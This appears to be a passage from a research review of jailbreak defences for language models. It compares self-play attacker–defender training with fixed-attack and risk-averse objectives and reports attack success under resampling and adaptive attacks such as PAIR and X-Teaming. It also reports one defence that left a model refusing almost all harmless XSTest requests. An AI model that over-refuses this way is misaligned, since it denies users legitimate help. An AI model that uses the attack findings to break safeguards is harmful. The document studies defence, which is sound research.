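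| Win rate on general instructions, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play reduced attack success by roughly a quarter to a third compared with training on fixed attacks. The self-play model answered slightly fewer harmless requests but had a higher win rate on general instructions, so the two models were compared at close to matched helpfulness. None of the risk-averse studies provides such a comparison.

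The results without the supervised data show why such matching is necessary. Without that data, self-play lowered attack success on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the win rate on general instructions fell to 21.0%. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tested a different defence that almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 92.4%. Self-play lowered the same model's win rate on general instructions from 24.7% to 21.4%.

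An attacker that adapts to the defender also finds more kinds of attack. When the defender stayed fixed, the trained attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The defender trained on a fixed set of attacks became nearly perfect at resisting them but did less well on new benchmarks. A risk measure applied to that set could have placed more weight on its most dangerous prompts, but it could not have added the missing tactics.

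The benchmark results do not show how well the models would withstand repeated sampling. After 10 attempts, the 37.2% success rate on WildJailbreak could remain unchanged or rise to as much as 99%, depending on how harm rates vary across requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts in response to the model. Success on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, but only from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which uses several turns of conversation. These attacks are closer to what a persistent attacker would do, but the paper reports only their final success rates, not how success depends on the number of attempts.

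Their theoretical guarantee has a related limitation. They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the defender's expected reward on any prompt is at least zero, the reward for a plain refusal. This still allows rare harmful responses. Suppose that 95% of responses to a prompt score 0.1 and the other 5% are harmful and score −1. The average is 0.045, which satisfies the guarantee, but an attacker with 100 draws would succeed more than 99% of the time.

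The evidence for using better prompts is currently stronger than the evidence for using a better risk measure. Self-play has been compared directly with fixed prompts on several models, with helpfulness reported, while the most relevant risk-averse results contain unexplained errors. No experiment has tried both methods on the same model, but they could well work together. A small batch of completions of a nearly safe prompt will almost never include a harmful one. If the self-play attacker finds a rewording with a harm rate of 10%, at least one of eight completions will be harmful 57% of the time. Self-play could then supply harmful completions for a risk-averse objective to suppress, though suppressing them on the reworded prompt might not suppress them on the original.

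### The missing test against resampling

The studies differ in what they treat as risk and in how they measure success.

| Study | Risk measure | How success was measured | Helpfulness and wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wu and colleagues, including RA-RLHF | CVaR over each prompt's completions | Worst 20% to 80% of 64 completions | Neither |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | CVaR or entropic risk of drift at each token | Drift, preference accuracy and single responses | Win rate only |
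| Jiang and colleagues | Risk-seeking entropic risk over each problem's answers | 1 to 1,024 answers | Mathematics only |
| Ren and colleagues | Weighted ranges of scores over bundles of questions | Mostly 1 to 16 answers | Reasoning and coding only |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | None | Single responses and adaptive attacks | Both |

None of these studies tests entropic risk against a resampling attacker at matched helpfulness. RePULSe comes closest, but its test with 1,000 completions covered only 10 prompts. Its comparisons also measured safety against average return instead of helpfulness on legitimate requests. Balashankar and colleagues trained against only four draws and applied the exponential to ranks.

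The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same judge and compute, varying only the objective among expected harm, CVaR, attack success at n and per-prompt entropic risk. Each objective would need several settings, so that the developer could compare models that answer equally many legitimate requests. To be useful, the experiment would need to measure attack success at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws on several hundred held-out requests. It would also need a version with a learned proposal or self-play, because otherwise all four objectives could fail simply for lack of harmful samples.
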